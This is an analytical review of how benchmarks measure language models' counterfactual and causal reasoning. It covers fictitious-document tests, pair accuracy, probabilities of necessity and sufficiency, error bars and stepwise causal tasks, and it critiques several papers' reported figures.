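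A program chooses numbers that satisfy all the rules. Claude Opus 4.6 invented the names, and Tighidet and colleagues searched Wikipedia and the web to make sure the names didn't already exist. The model also drafted the questions and rules, which 15 people then checked. Almost half of the question-answer pairs needed human correction, and the whole process took about 200 hours.

In one fictitious passage, a country called Velanthor is liberated in 1938 and adopts a new system of government in 1949. The question is how many years passed between the two events, and the correct answer is 11. The original passage appears to be about France, which was liberated in 1944 and established the Fifth Republic in 1958, so its answer would be 14. The small model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct answered 9 for Velanthor, which is wrong but isn't the answer for France either.

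The correct answer changes with the replacements for a third of the questions and stays the same for another third. The rest ask for information that the document doesn't contain, so the correct response is "Cannot be determined". Each group includes questions that only require finding a fact and questions that require arithmetic, reasoning about time, or other inferences.

The matching is the main advance over CofCA, a 2024 benchmark of multi-step questions on which models also scored lower on fictitious material. Tighidet and colleagues object that CofCA used different passages and questions for its factual and fictitious parts, so the fictitious part may just have been harder. The fictitious questions also have no original versions to compare with, so nobody can check whether a wrong answer repeats the original fact. The objection about difficulty also applies, less severely, to the separate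 samples of sums in different bases.

The table shows results for five of the nine models. The last two columns give the change in percentage points on reasoning questions, first for those whose answer changes and then for those whose answer stays the same.

| Model | Original documents | Fictitious documents | Error rate multiplied by | Answer changes | Answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
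| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67% | 92.30% | 1.78 | −7.8 | −1.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.67% | 90.28% | 1.53 | −8.0 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.75% | 88.80% | 1.36 | −6.6 | −1.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.92% | 75.61% | 1.28 | −8.1 | −3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.25% | 76.88% | 1.06 | −6.6 | +1.5 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall accuracy fell by only 3.37 points, but its error rate rose from 4.33% to 7.70%, a 78% increase. All nine models did significantly worse on reasoning questions whose answers changed, with drops of 6.5 to 8.1 points.

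More reasoning didn't remove the gap. GPT-OSS-20B lost 3.1 points on fictitious documents at its lowest reasoning setting and about 4.4 at the two higher ones. OLMo-3-7B-Think, which reasons before it answers, was much more accurate than the version that doesn't, but lost more points on fictitious documents.

### Did the models repeat the original facts?

Tighidet and colleagues next checked whether wrong answers about the fictitious documents matched the original answers, as "14" would have for Velanthor. Their measure of such matches ranges from 1.0% to 3.2% across the nine models on reasoning questions. They conclude that models rarely repeat a remembered fact instead of reasoning.

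These figures don't fit Tighidet and colleagues' description of them as shares of the wrong answers. On questions that only require finding a fact, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 41 wrong answers and has a rate of 1.0%, but 1% of 41 is less than half an answer. For a follow-up test, Tighidet and colleagues calculated the share for each question and then averaged over all questions, counting those with no wrong answers as zero. The main figures fit the same method.

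The true share of wrong answers that repeat the original fact may therefore be higher. Claude's rate of 2.0% on 300 reasoning questions equals six questions whose wrong answers all matched the original. Each question has ten versions, so those six could account for 6 to 60 of Claude's 325 wrong answers, or between 2% and 19%. The upper limit is lower for the other models. Copying still explains only a minority of the errors, but the published percentages make the evidence for this look stronger than it is.

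Changing every name might also have removed the cue that would trigger a memory. To test this, Tighidet and colleagues kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. The rates for four models, calculated in the same way, stayed between 2.0% and 3.2%.

Even a rate of zero wouldn't prove that the models never used recall, because the measure covers only altered documents. Suppose a model mixes up the dates in the passage about France. It may still produce the correct answer, 14, from recall. If it makes the same mistake in the passage about Velanthor, it has no memorized answer and gives an arbitrary number such as 9. Recall would then have raised the score on the original documents without causing any of the wrong answers on the altered ones.

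The results for questions whose answers stay the same fit this explanation. Claude lost 7.8 points on reasoning questions when the answer changed but only 1.7 when it didn't, and the smaller drop is not statistically significant. The documents were equally unfamiliar in both cases, but a remembered answer was still correct when the answer hadn't changed. However, the two groups contain different questions, and an invented name may be harder to reproduce than a familiar one.

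Another result is evidence against recall as the cause of the drop. If recall were the cause, the drop should be larger for documents with more famous names. Tighidet and colleagues counted how often the original names appeared in OLMo-3-7B-Think's training data and found no clear relationship between that count and the size of the drop. But how often a name appears is only a rough guide to whether a model remembers a particular fact about it.

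### Using the method for query pairs

Each fictitious document in MemoReason describes a new case, and the model only has to answer a factual query about it. None of the queries are "what if" questions, which would change an event and keep the rest of the case fixed, so a high score doesn't show that a model can follow the effects of a change.

The replacement method carries over. A designer can write a factual and a counterfactual query about a familiar case, then replace the names and numbers in both. For example, a designer could do this with the mountain question from IfQA and add a short passage that gives the heights.

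| Passage | Factual query: which mountain is highest? | Counterfactual query: which would be highest if that mountain lost 300 metres? |
|---|---|---|
| Everest is 8,848 metres high and K2 is 8,611 | Everest | K2 |
| On an invented planet, Mount Brannoth is 6,240 metres high and Mount Tesk is 6,015 | Mount Brannoth | Mount Tesk |

The rules must now also cover the counterfactual case. MemoReason's rule about order would allow Mount Tesk to be 5,700 metres high, since Mount Brannoth would still be taller. But Mount Brannoth would then remain taller even after losing 300 metres, so the counterfactual would no longer change the answer. The designer needs an extra rule that the difference in height must be less than 300 metres.

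The four scores then help separate the effect of unfamiliar names and numbers from the model's reliance on familiarity. Suppose the invented version lowers a model's score by 2 points on factual queries and by 15 on counterfactual ones. Unfamiliar names and numbers probably account for about 2 points of the larger drop. The other 13 are some evidence that the model relied on familiarity when it answered the counterfactual queries, although unfamiliar names may also cause more trouble in longer problems.

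A third version can test for recall more directly by keeping the real names and changing one height. If the passage gives K2 a height of 8,500 metres, Everest would still be the highest at 8,548. A model that answers "K2" may have remembered the usual solution or subtracted wrongly, so the designer should also include a version with the same heights and invented names. If the model gets that version right but still answers "K2" for the real mountains, poor arithmetic is an unlikely explanation.

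## Scoring the two answers together

Many benchmarks publish separate accuracies for factual and counterfactual queries. These two figures set limits on pair accuracy but don't determine it.

### What two averages leave open

Suppose a model answers 100 query pairs and gets 80% of each kind of query right. If its 20 factual errors and 20 counterfactual errors fall in the same 20 pairs, both answers are right in the other 80 pairs. If the errors all fall in different pairs, both answers are right in only 60. Pair accuracy can therefore be anywhere from 60% to 80%. If the two kinds of error were independent, it would be about 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%.

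Pair accuracy can't be higher than the lower of the two accuracies or lower than their sum minus 100%. The gap between these limits is normally the error rate on the easier query. A model that gets every factual query right has a pair accuracy equal to its counterfactual accuracy, so scoring the pair adds nothing. This is common in text benchmarks, where the passage often states the factual answer. Pair accuracy is more informative with photographs and videos, where models also make many factual errors.

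*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), a study of how language models classify hate speech, also tested models on pairs of original and edited texts. Pair accuracy was always within 0.8 percentage points of the product of the accuracies on the original and edited texts. On one set of reviews, for example, DeepSeek's accuracies were 95.5% and 92.0%, which have a product of 87.9%, and its pair accuracy was 87.7%. The study concludes that pair accuracy mostly restates the separate scores. But with accuracies that high, pair accuracy had to be between 87.5% and 92.0%, so it could not have differed much from the product.

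*TimeLitmus* (2026), a benchmark on predicting how events affect a series of measurements, reports pair accuracy minus this product. A negative value means the model got both answers right less often than expected from its separate accuracies.

Pair accuracy also treats all failures alike. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) sorts them with a two-letter code, where A is the correct factual answer, B is the correct counterfactual answer and O is anything else. For the student who scored 78 and would have scored 85 with a tutor, the main codes are:

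| Code | Answers | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| AB | 78, 85 | Got both right |
| AA | 78, 78 | Copied the factual answer |
| AO | 78, 83 | Changed the answer, but to the wrong number |
| BB | 85, 85 | Gave the hypothetical score both times |
| BA | 85, 78 | Swapped the answers |

The study reports how often a model gets both queries right (AB), as a share of all pairs and as a share of pairs where it got the factual query right. These two measures can rank models differently. Suppose two models are tested on 100 pairs. Model 1 gets 90 factual queries right and gets both queries right in 60 pairs. Model 2 gets 60 factual queries right and gets both right in 54 pairs. Model 1 has the higher pair accuracy, 60% to 54%. But when the factual answer is correct, Model 2 also gets the counterfactual right 90% of the time, compared with 67% for Model 1.

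The second measure separates failures of inference from failures to read the case, but it also compares the models on different pairs. The 60 cases where the weaker model answered the factual query correctly may have been the easy ones. Comparing the models only on pairs where both answered that query correctly would avoid this.

### Copying and reversing

In yes-or-no pairs, a model can get a respectable score on the counterfactual queries without working out any consequences. Suppose the answer changes in 70 of 100 pairs and a model gets every factual query right. It then scores 70% on the counterfactual queries if it always reverses its factual answer, and 30% if it always copies it.

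| What the model does after a correct factual answer | 70 changing, 30 preserving | 50 of each | Answer-changing pairs only | Answer-preserving pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies it | 30% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Reverses it | 70% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

When the answer changes in half the pairs and stays the same in the other half, a model gains no advantage by always reversing its factual answer for the counterfactual query. The score to beat is then a pair accuracy of 50%, which a model that can answer the factual queries gets just by copying those answers. Random guessing gets 25%.

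Copying, reversing and tossing a coin each score 50% overall on a balanced benchmark, so telling them apart requires separate scores for answer-changing and answer-preserving pairs, as in the last two columns. Adding those two scores together shows whether a model does better than these strategies, which all total 100%, as does any random mixture of them. A model that scores 40% on answer-changing pairs and 90% on answer-preserving ones totals 130%, so it has some ability to tell which answers should change, although it copies too often.

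The answers also need balancing. If every answer-changing pair goes from "no" to "yes", a model can get all of them right by saying "yes" to every hypothetical question. Using equal numbers of the four answer patterns (yes to yes, yes to no, no to yes and no to no) prevents this.

### Necessity and sufficiency

The share of pairs whose answer changes has a causal meaning. Pearl defines two probabilities for a cause and an effect that can each be present (x, y) or absent (x′, y′):

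PN = P(Y_x′ = y′ | X = x, Y = y)

PS = P(Y_x = y | X = x′, Y = y′)

Among cases where both the cause and the effect occurred, the probability of necessity (PN) is the share in which the effect would not have occurred without the cause. Among cases where neither occurred, the probability of sufficiency (PS) is the share in which adding the cause would have produced the effect. Each is therefore the share of pairs in its group whose factual and counterfactual answers differ. When computed from a model's answers, both are 0 if the model always repeats its factual answer for the counterfactual query and 1 if it always reverses it.

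González and Nori used these probabilities to test language models in *Does Reasoning Emerge?* The divisibility problem covers the whole numbers from 1 to 400. The cause is divisibility by 3, and the effect is divisibility by 6. One counterfactual query is whether 10 would be divisible by 6 if it had 3 as a prime factor and kept all its other factors. It would, because 10 is even.

The range contains 66 numbers divisible by 6, and none of them would be divisible by 6 without the factor 3, so PN is 1. Another 267 numbers are not divisible by 3. Of these, 134 are even and would become divisible by 6 if they gained that factor, so PS is 134/267, or 0.50. GPT-4's answers implied a PN of 0.984 and a PS of 0.505. This was the only problem on which any of the three models tested (GPT-2, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4) came close to both true values.

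González and Nori didn't count the cases directly. They used a formula that is valid only when the cause never prevents the effect:

PN = [P(y) − P(y | do(x′))] / P(x, y)

For the divisibility problem, PN is (0.165 − 0) / 0.165 = 1, where 0.165 is 66/400. To see how errors affect this result, the researchers randomly changed some of the correct counterfactual answers. When each answer had a 5% chance of being changed, the estimated PN fell to between 0.5 and 0.9. At 20%, it became negative, which is impossible for a probability. They argue that a low counterfactual error rate can therefore make a model's reasoning look better than it is.

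Most of this fall comes from the formula, though. If 5% of the answers are wrong, P(y | do(x′)) rises from 0 to 0.05, and PN becomes (0.165 − 0.05) / 0.165 = 0.70. If 20% are wrong, PN is −0.21. A direct count over the 66 relevant numbers would give about 0.95 at the 5% error rate and 0.80 at 20%, so the error rates weren't as misleading as the formula makes them seem.

The formula gives the wrong PN for another of their problems, which asks whether the sum of three whole numbers is even. Changing one of the numbers from even to odd always changes the answer, so PN is 1 by definition. But an even number can also prevent an even sum, when exactly one of the other two numbers is odd. This breaks the formula's condition, and the result is (0.5 − 0.5) / 0.25 = 0. A model that answered "yes" to every question would also get 0. González and Nori report that GPT-2 had an accurate PN on this problem,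 which may be only a coincidence of this kind.

### Right on average, wrong in most cases

Even a correctly calculated PN can hide errors, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose that a cause and effect both occur in ten cases, and that the cause was necessary in six of them. A model gets all ten factual queries right but gives these counterfactual answers:

| Was the cause necessary? | What the model's answer implies | Cases |
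|---|---|---|
| Yes | Necessary | 3 |
| Yes | Not necessary | 3 |
| No | Necessary | 3 |
| No | Not necessary | 1 |

The model treats the cause as necessary in six of the ten cases, so its estimated probability of necessity (PN) is 0.6. This matches the true PN, even though the model misjudged six of the cases.

Hüyük and colleagues designed their measures to detect this. The factual and counterfactual error rates are the shares of wrong answers to each kind of query, 0 and 0.6 in the example. They also label every case "necessary", "not necessary" or, if the cause or effect was absent, "not relevant". The necessity inconsistency rate, also 0.6 in the example, is the share of cases where the label implied by the model's answers differs from the true one. The sufficiency inconsistency rate works the same way for cases where neither the cause nor the effect occurred.

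These rates are averages over all cases, including irrelevant ones. If the ten cases belonged to a set of 100 and the cause was absent in the other 90, the necessity inconsistency rate would be only 0.06, although the model would still be wrong in six of the ten relevant cases. A low rate may just mean that the cause and effect rarely occur together, so the number of relevant cases should appear next to the rate.

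Hüyük and colleagues add two more rates for cases where only the cause or only the effect occurred, and average all four. A wrong counterfactual answer after a correct factual one affects one of the four rates, while a wrong factual answer affects two because it also puts the case in the wrong group.

Because of this weighting, the average inconsistency rate is not a substitute for pair accuracy. Suppose one model gets both queries right in 50 of 100 pairs and both wrong in the rest, while another gets every factual query right and every counterfactual query wrong. Both have an average inconsistency rate of 0.25, but the first has a pair accuracy of 50% and the second has 0%.

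### Training on both kinds of query

Hüyük and colleagues used these measures to test whether training on pairs improves a small model, Phi-3 mini. Their main puzzle is about candies at a party. Anna is happy with at least 4 candies and Bill with at least 6. Dave is happy if Anna and Bill both are, or if he gets at least 10.

Suppose Anna gets 5 candies, Bill 7 and Dave 3. Dave is happy, but he would not be if Anna were unhappy for some other reason, so Anna's happiness was necessary for his. If Dave had 11 candies, he would be happy whether or not Anna was.

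Training only on factual queries or only on counterfactual ones reduced errors on that kind of query but didn't improve the sufficiency inconsistency rate. The best results came from a method that shows the model both queries in one conversation and rewards pairs of answers that imply the right causal label.

Hüyük and colleagues' focus on sufficiency is questionable here. They chose it because they consider Anna's happiness more sufficient than necessary for Dave's. If each child is equally likely to get any number of candies from 1 to 12, the rules give the opposite result, with a probability of necessity (PN) of 0.64 and a probability of sufficiency (PS) of 0.58. Sufficiency also concerns only cases where Anna is unhappy, a quarter of the total.

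Hüyük and colleagues also tested three more realistic problems. In one, the prompt gives rules for choosing between surgery and other therapy for breast cancer. One possible counterfactual query is what treatment a patient would have had if her tumour had been larger. The table shows results on new patients. They don't report pair accuracy, but it can be calculated from their other figures as 100% plus the factual error rate minus four times the average inconsistency rate.

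| Training | Factual errors | Counterfactual errors | Average inconsistency | Pair accuracy (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 28.9% | 17.1% | 55.1% |
| Example answers, factual only | 3.1% | 20.8% | 6.6% | 76.6% |
| Example answers, both kinds | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 98.3% |
| Preferences between single answers, both kinds | 12.5% | 8.7% | 7.3% | 83.5% |
| Preferences between pairs of answers | 9.6% | 5.2% | 5.6% | 87.0% |

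Factual training alone nearly eliminated factual errors but left a counterfactual error rate of 21%. Training on simple example answers to both kinds of query worked best, ahead of the method designed for pairs. Across all three problems, training on both kinds cut the average inconsistency rate to about half that of the untrained model, compared with about three quarters for factual training alone. Doubling the number of cases in the factual training only lowered the rate to about two thirds of the untrained model's, so the extra questions don't explain the difference.

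These gains could come from learning one set of treatment rules well, so Hüyük and colleagues also tested the models on causal relations they hadn't trained on. A model trained on how A affects B and how B affects C usually improved on how A affects C. But when training covered the tested cause but a different effect, inconsistency rose to 1.1 to 1.8 times the untrained level, and the pair-based method did worst.

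### Yes-or-no pairs from school mathematics

Hüyük and colleagues wrote their puzzles by hand. *RE-IMAGINE* automates the process for GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. A program takes a Python solution to each problem, changes a value in the code and reruns it to get the new answer. GPT-4o writes the change as an assumption added to the problem. Another version turns one quantity and the final answer into yes-or-no conditions, so that necessity and sufficiency apply.

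For example, a farmer collects 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, earning $18. The factual query is whether she earns less than $20, and the answer is "yes". If she had not baked, she would have earned $26, so the counterfactual answer is "no". Baking was therefore necessary for her to earn less than $20. With a limit of $30, both answers would be "yes".

On 50 such problems, o1 had the lowest inconsistency rates, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the small Llama models had the highest. All of these models are long out of date. A manual check found 6.7% of the numerical counterfactuals invalid, but *RE-IMAGINE* gives no such figure for the yes-or-no version.

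Added assumptions make problems longer, but length can't fully explain why they make them harder. In the numerical results, average accuracy across the models was lower on problems with a changed assumption and three calculation steps than on original problems with seven steps. The unfamiliar format may also contribute, because the prompt's eight worked examples were all ordinary problems. Most models did much better when the examples showed an original problem together with its altered version.

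### Allowing for chance

A different set of 50 problems might have put the models in a different order. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions. The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary between such samples. For a score p on n independent pairs, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score.

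When two models answer the same pairs, a paired test gives a more precise comparison. The table shows made-up results for 500 pairs.

| | Model B gets both queries right | Model B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Model A gets both queries right | 310 | 55 |
| Model A doesn't | 30 | 105 |

Model A's pair accuracy is 73% and model B's is 68%. If the two scores came from separate sets of pairs, the 95% interval for the difference would run from −0.6 to 10.6 points, so the models might be equally good. Since both models answered the same pairs, a paired test can give each pair a value of 1 if only A succeeds, −1 if only B does and 0 otherwise. The average is still 5 points, but the interval narrows to between 1.4 and 8.6 because the 415 pairs on which the models agree add less noise. The same test can compare one model's factual and counterfactual accuracy, since both come from the same cases.

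All of this assumes the pairs are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose the 500 pairs come from 50 photographs, ten pairs for each. A model that misreads a photograph may get all ten wrong. In the extreme case, where the ten pairs always succeed or fail together, the benchmark contains only 50 independent results. A pair accuracy of 70% then has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, instead of the 4 points the simple formula gives for 500 pairs.

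Real benchmarks fall between these extremes. Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error on one reading test, DROP, but raised it by only 10% on another, RACE-H. The designer therefore has to calculate the effect for each benchmark.

A simple way to do this is to resample whole source cases:

1. Draw 50 photographs at random from the original 50, allowing repeats.
2. Keep all ten pairs for each photograph drawn, and calculate the pair accuracy.
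3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Tighidet and colleagues do this with whole documents in MemoReason. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the same with questions that have several paraphrases. It also cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026) is a software library for such paired and grouped comparisons.

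Asking a model the same question several times doesn't create new cases either, but averaging the answers removes some of their randomness. In Miller's example, where question difficulty ranges evenly from very hard to very easy, four answers per question halve the variance of the score, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that combining averaging with paired comparisons can reveal much smaller differences between models.

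Beyond that, the only remedy is to add more cases. Under Miller's example assumptions, an evaluation needs about 970 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two models. With 50 questions, as in the yes-or-no test from *RE-IMAGINE*, the difference would have to be about 13 points for the same chance of detection. Writing twenty pairs about each of 50 photographs would produce 1,000 pairs, but it wouldn't help much if a model tends to get all the pairs about a photograph right or all of them wrong.

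## Testing each step of the reasoning separately

A low pair accuracy shows that a model often fails, but not where its reasoning goes wrong. In the tutoring example, a model that answers 79 instead of 85 may have failed to recognise study time as a mediator, or may have recognised it but failed to recalculate it. A designer can tell these errors apart by testing each step separately.

Yang and colleagues, who devised that example, split the work into four tasks.

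| Task | What the model has to produce | Tutoring example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the variables | The factual exposure, covariates, mediator and outcome | No tutoring; low income; 5 hours; 78 |
| 2. Draw the graph | The arrows between them | Tutoring → study time, and so on |
| 3. Find the intervention | The new value of the exposure | Tutoring |
| 4. Infer the results | The new mediator and outcome | 9 hours; 85 |

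Each task comes with the correct results of the earlier tasks, so a wrong answer in Task 4 can't come from picking the wrong exposure in Task 1.

Giving the model correct results has a drawback because they also act as hints. Telling a model that study time is the mediator is close to telling it to recalculate study time. A model that answers 79 without these hints might well answer 85 in Task 4.

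Separate tests also don't show how errors accumulate. If a model gets each of the four steps right 90% of the time, its errors are independent, and any wrong step makes the answer wrong, it will answer correctly in only 66% of cases. The real loss may be smaller because some errors don't change the answer. For example, a model can tell that an unopened chest stays closed without naming the lock as the mediator.

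None of the tasks covers abduction, the step of inferring hidden variables, although Yang and colleagues describe it as part of counterfactual reasoning. A model that skips abduction fails Task 4, but the score doesn't show why. Vashishtha and colleagues wrote programs with a hidden number, which test that step better.

### The scores

Yang and colleagues use plain accuracy for Task 3 and F1 for the others, where an answer can contain several items. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's items that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct items that the model found:

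F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the treasure chest record, the correct covariates are the woman's key and her strength. A model that lists both, plus the weight of the lid, has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.8, or 80 on a scale of 100.

The table shows GPT-5's F1 scores on five of the 11 datasets. The last two columns are from Task 4.

| Dataset | Exposure | Covariates | Mediator | Outcome | New mediator | New outcome |
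|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRASS (what-if questions) | 92.3 | 91.1 | 87.4 | 91.7 | 92.1 | 88.0 |
| Arithmetic | 88.2 | 86.5 | 82.1 | 85.6 | 87.8 | 82.7 |
| CVQA (counting in photographs) | 74.7 | 72.3 | 69.6 | 75.2 | 79.2 | 72.0 |
| COCO (captions) | 72.8 | 70.2 | 67.3 | 73.4 | 77.8 | 70.1 |
| Open-Critic (code) | 71.7 | 69.4 | 66.3 | 70.6 | 75.3 | 69.4 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models cannot reason along causal chains, even when given the causal structure. GPT-5's scores don't support this very well. On Open-Critic it scored 69.4 for the counterfactual outcome, but only 70.6 for the factual one, which requires no counterfactual reasoning. Across the 11 datasets, its counterfactual score was never more than 4.8 points below its factual score. Most of the gap between CRASS and Open-Critic must therefore come from something that affects both scores, such as reading code or grading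 answers about it. The conclusion fits weaker models better, such as Llama 4 Scout, whose score on CRASS fell from 87.4 for the factual outcome to 63.5 for the counterfactual one.

GPT-5 also scored 4.7 to 12.5 points higher on the new mediator than on the original one in all 11 datasets. The hints probably explain this, because a model that is told the lock was released in the factual case only has to infer that the lock now stays shut.

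Yang and colleagues don't explain how they matched a model's wording to the reference when grading. For the unopened chest, the reference exposure is "omission of opening action", and a correct answer might share no words with it. On Open-Critic, one reference outcome is "Bugged code with limited iterations", but the program's two bugs cancel out, so its innermost loop runs 1,000 times, as in the correct version. A model that traced the code correctly could lose marks.

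If each record has one exposure and the grader marks it right or wrong, an average of 92.3 implies a standard deviation of about 27 points across records, but the reported figure is 4.6. The grader may have given partial credit for similar wording, in which case the scores partly measure phrasing.

### What a good graph shows

Graph drawing appears to be the models' strongest skill, with most F1 scores above 0.9, but nearly all the reference graphs follow one template. In this template, the covariates point to the exposure, mediator and outcome; the exposure points to the mediator and outcome; and the mediator points to the outcome.

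Since Task 2 supplies the variables and their roles, a simple program could draw all these arrows without reading the case. It would score about 0.97 on average on the factual graphs in the twelve published records. Yang and colleagues attribute the high scores to the task being rule-based. The scores show that models can apply the template, but not that they can work out what causes what.

A better test would include cases where some of the usual arrows are wrong. The repaired plate graph, for instance, has only four of the template's six arrows. The simple program would still get an F1 of 0.8 on it, so the designer should also report how often a model draws an arrow that doesn't belong.

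Models also did well on Task 3, but the query usually states the new value outright, as in "What if the woman had not opened the chest?", so they have little to identify.

### Gains from tools and prompts

Yang and colleagues next tried to improve the weak steps. They added specialised tools, such as an object detector for photographs and a code analyser for programs, to help models find the exposure, covariates and outcome. They report gains of 1.2 to 32 points.

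Some of these gains are impossible because they would raise a score above the maximum of 100. Llama 4 Scout scored 73.6 for the exposure on the counting questions, so a gain of 32.0 would take it to 105.6. Three of its other results would also exceed 100, the highest being 108.1.

For the mediator and the counterfactual results, they tried three prompting methods:

- reasoning step by step;
- making five attempts and taking the most common answer;
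- exploring a tree of possible lines of reasoning.

These raised scores for the counterfactual outcome by 2 to 6 points. The tree method chose between lines of reasoning partly by how closely their wording resembled the task, which doesn't reliably indicate whether they are correct. It also led models to answer "overexertion" instead of "dehydration" for the marathon runner, so part of its apparent weakness may come from an answer key that accepts only one reasonable mediator. A fairer key would list every mediator that the case supports.

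Tools and prompting together raised GPT-5's outcome score by 9.0 points on CRASS and 5.3 on Open-Critic. The combined gain was larger than the sum of the separate gains in 11 of the 16 comparisons. Yang and colleagues report that the combined gain differs from the sum and attribute this to errors that accumulate from step to step, but such errors should make the combined gain smaller.

The baseline is also puzzling, because the paper measures these gains against the Task 4 scores, for which the models supposedly already had the correct variables. Better identification of the variables should then make no difference, yet it reportedly added 1.2 to 4.2 points. The paper doesn't give a total score for models that worked through all four steps unaided, which would show how much errors accumulate.

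A small experiment on Open-Critic comes closer to measuring this. The model had to infer a mediator from information one, two or three steps earlier. o4-mini's F1 score was 72.2 at one step, 63.5 at two and 9.7 at three. If the third step had lowered the score by the same proportion as the second, the last score would have been about 56. All four models fell to 12.1 or less at three steps. Such a sudden drop doesn't look like a gradual accumulation of errors, and a problem with the longest items could also have caused it.

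Another problem affects all these results. The prompt asks for eight labelled lines, with the counterfactual outcome last, but the listed settings stop the output at the first line break. Applied literally, they would cut off everything after the first line, which gives the exposure. The models evidently produced more than that, so the listed settings can't fully describe how the experiments ran.

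The other problem is that all 66 published scores for Qwen3-VL are identical to the May 2025 version's scores for Qwen-VL, a different model. Llama 4 Maverick's 22 scores in Task 4 are also each 0.7 to 0.9 points below the earlier scores for GPT-4o, and two unrelated models are very unlikely to differ by almost the same amount on every dataset. GPT-5's scores have no earlier counterpart, but without an explanation or the raw outputs, none of the figures is strong evidence about what models can do.

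### Where complete solutions go wrong

Another approach is to let a model solve the whole problem and then find its mistake. Chen and colleagues did this for CounterBench, the set of questions about chains of invented events. They sorted the errors into three groups:

- wrong relations, where the model misread the graph or the given values (12%);
- wrong inference, where it read these correctly but worked out the outcome incorrectly (86%);
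- wrong conclusion, where it worked out the outcome correctly and then gave a contradictory answer (2%).

The percentages come from a sample of only 50 cases, so the true share of inference errors could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 93%. CounterBench also states every causal rule explicitly, which makes the graph easy to read. In a story like the one about the surgeon, a model would have to work out the causal relations and might make more mistakes in that step.

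Reading and inference can be hard to separate. In the question about Nuv and Wrox, Plog happens when Druk doesn't. One model listed all nine arrows correctly, including the one from Druk to Plog, but then reasoned that without Druk there would be no Plog. It wrongly concluded that Wrox wouldn't happen.

The arrow shows that Druk affects Plog, but not that Druk prevents it. A model can therefore draw the correct graph and still miss the negation. None of the four tasks from Yang and colleagues would reveal this error before the final answer. Between the graph and the outcome, a designer could add a task in which the model states the rule behind each variable, such as "Plog happens if and only if Druk doesn't."

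Chen and colleagues do ask for these rules in the prompt they designed, and with it the model answered the Nuv question correctly. The prompt also changed the mix of errors, to 46% inference and 50% relations. They describe the rise in relation errors as relative, since the total number of errors fell, but the total didn't fall far enough to fully explain the rise. GPT-4o's error rate fell from 24.2% to 10.6% of all questions. If the sampled percentages apply to GPT-4o, its inference errors fell from about 21% of questions to 5%, while its relation errors rose from about 3% to 5%.

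The samples are too small to be sure of that rise. Part of it may also come from a change in how errors are labeled, because an omitted "not" can be seen as a reading error once the model has to write down the rule.

### Checking the parts against the whole

*Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's answers about parts of a causal path agree with its answer about the whole path. The measure is the probability of necessity and sufficiency, the share of cases in which the effect would occur with the cause but not without it.

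A party with three guests can illustrate the check. Celine is happy if Xinyu is happy or if she gets at least 7 candies herself. Yasmin is happy if Celine is happy or if she gets at least 7 herself. Each guest is equally likely to get any number of candies from 1 to 10.

Xinyu's happiness determines Celine's only when Celine gets fewer than 7 candies, which happens 60% of the time. Celine's happiness determines Yasmin's only when Yasmin gets fewer than 7, which also happens 60% of the time. Xinyu's happiness therefore determines Yasmin's only when both Celine and Yasmin get fewer than 7, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%.

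A designer can estimate all three probabilities from a model's yes-or-no answers about many candy distributions, then multiply the first two and compare the product with the third. The table shows four possible outcomes.

| Xinyu → Celine | Celine → Yasmin | Product | Xinyu → Yasmin, tested directly | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 36% | 36% | Correct and consistent |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | Consistent but wrong |
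| 60% | 60% | 36% | 50% | Correct about each part, wrong about the whole |
| 58% | 58% | 33.6% | 39% | Every figure within 10% of the truth, but the last two differ by more than 10% |

Comparing a model's answers with each other gives information that checking them against an answer key does not. A model with the results in the second row has misjudged both links but combined them correctly. A model with the results in the third row has understood both links but not combined them.

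Multiplication works only if every route from cause to effect passes through the middle variable and the causes never prevent their effects. The tutoring example breaks the first condition because tutoring raises the score directly as well as through study time. Average effects in a linear model like that one also multiply along a path, which gives 6 points for the path through study time, but the full effect is 7. A designer who forgot the direct arrow would mark a correct set of answers as inconsistent.

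Maasch and colleagues used a party of eight people, where every route from Xinyu to Yasmin passes through Celine and then Daphne. Of the seven models they tested, all now long out of date, only o1 was both correct and consistent.

GPT-4o, with two worked examples in its prompt, nearly matched the pattern in the third row. On average, more than 95% of the estimates obtained by multiplying its results for the parts were within 10% of the true value. When it was asked directly about Xinyu's effect on Yasmin, none of its estimates were that close.

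In one problem, Daphne is happy if Celine is happy or if Daphne has at least 7 candies. GPT-4o correctly worked out that Celine was happy, but then stated that Daphne was unhappy because she had only 5 candies. From this it wrongly concluded that Emma, Fox and Yasmin were unhappy too. The mistake would not have spread if the prompt had supplied Daphne's correct state, as Yang and colleagues do with earlier results.

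For most models, errors grew with the number of people between cause and effect. The measure exaggerates this growth because it divides each error by the true probability, which shrinks as the path gets longer. If each link has a probability of 60%, an error of 3 percentage points is 5% of the true value for one link and 39% for a chain of five. This doesn't explain why GPT-4o failed on the whole path, because multiplying its results for the parts gave an answer that passed the same test against the same true value.

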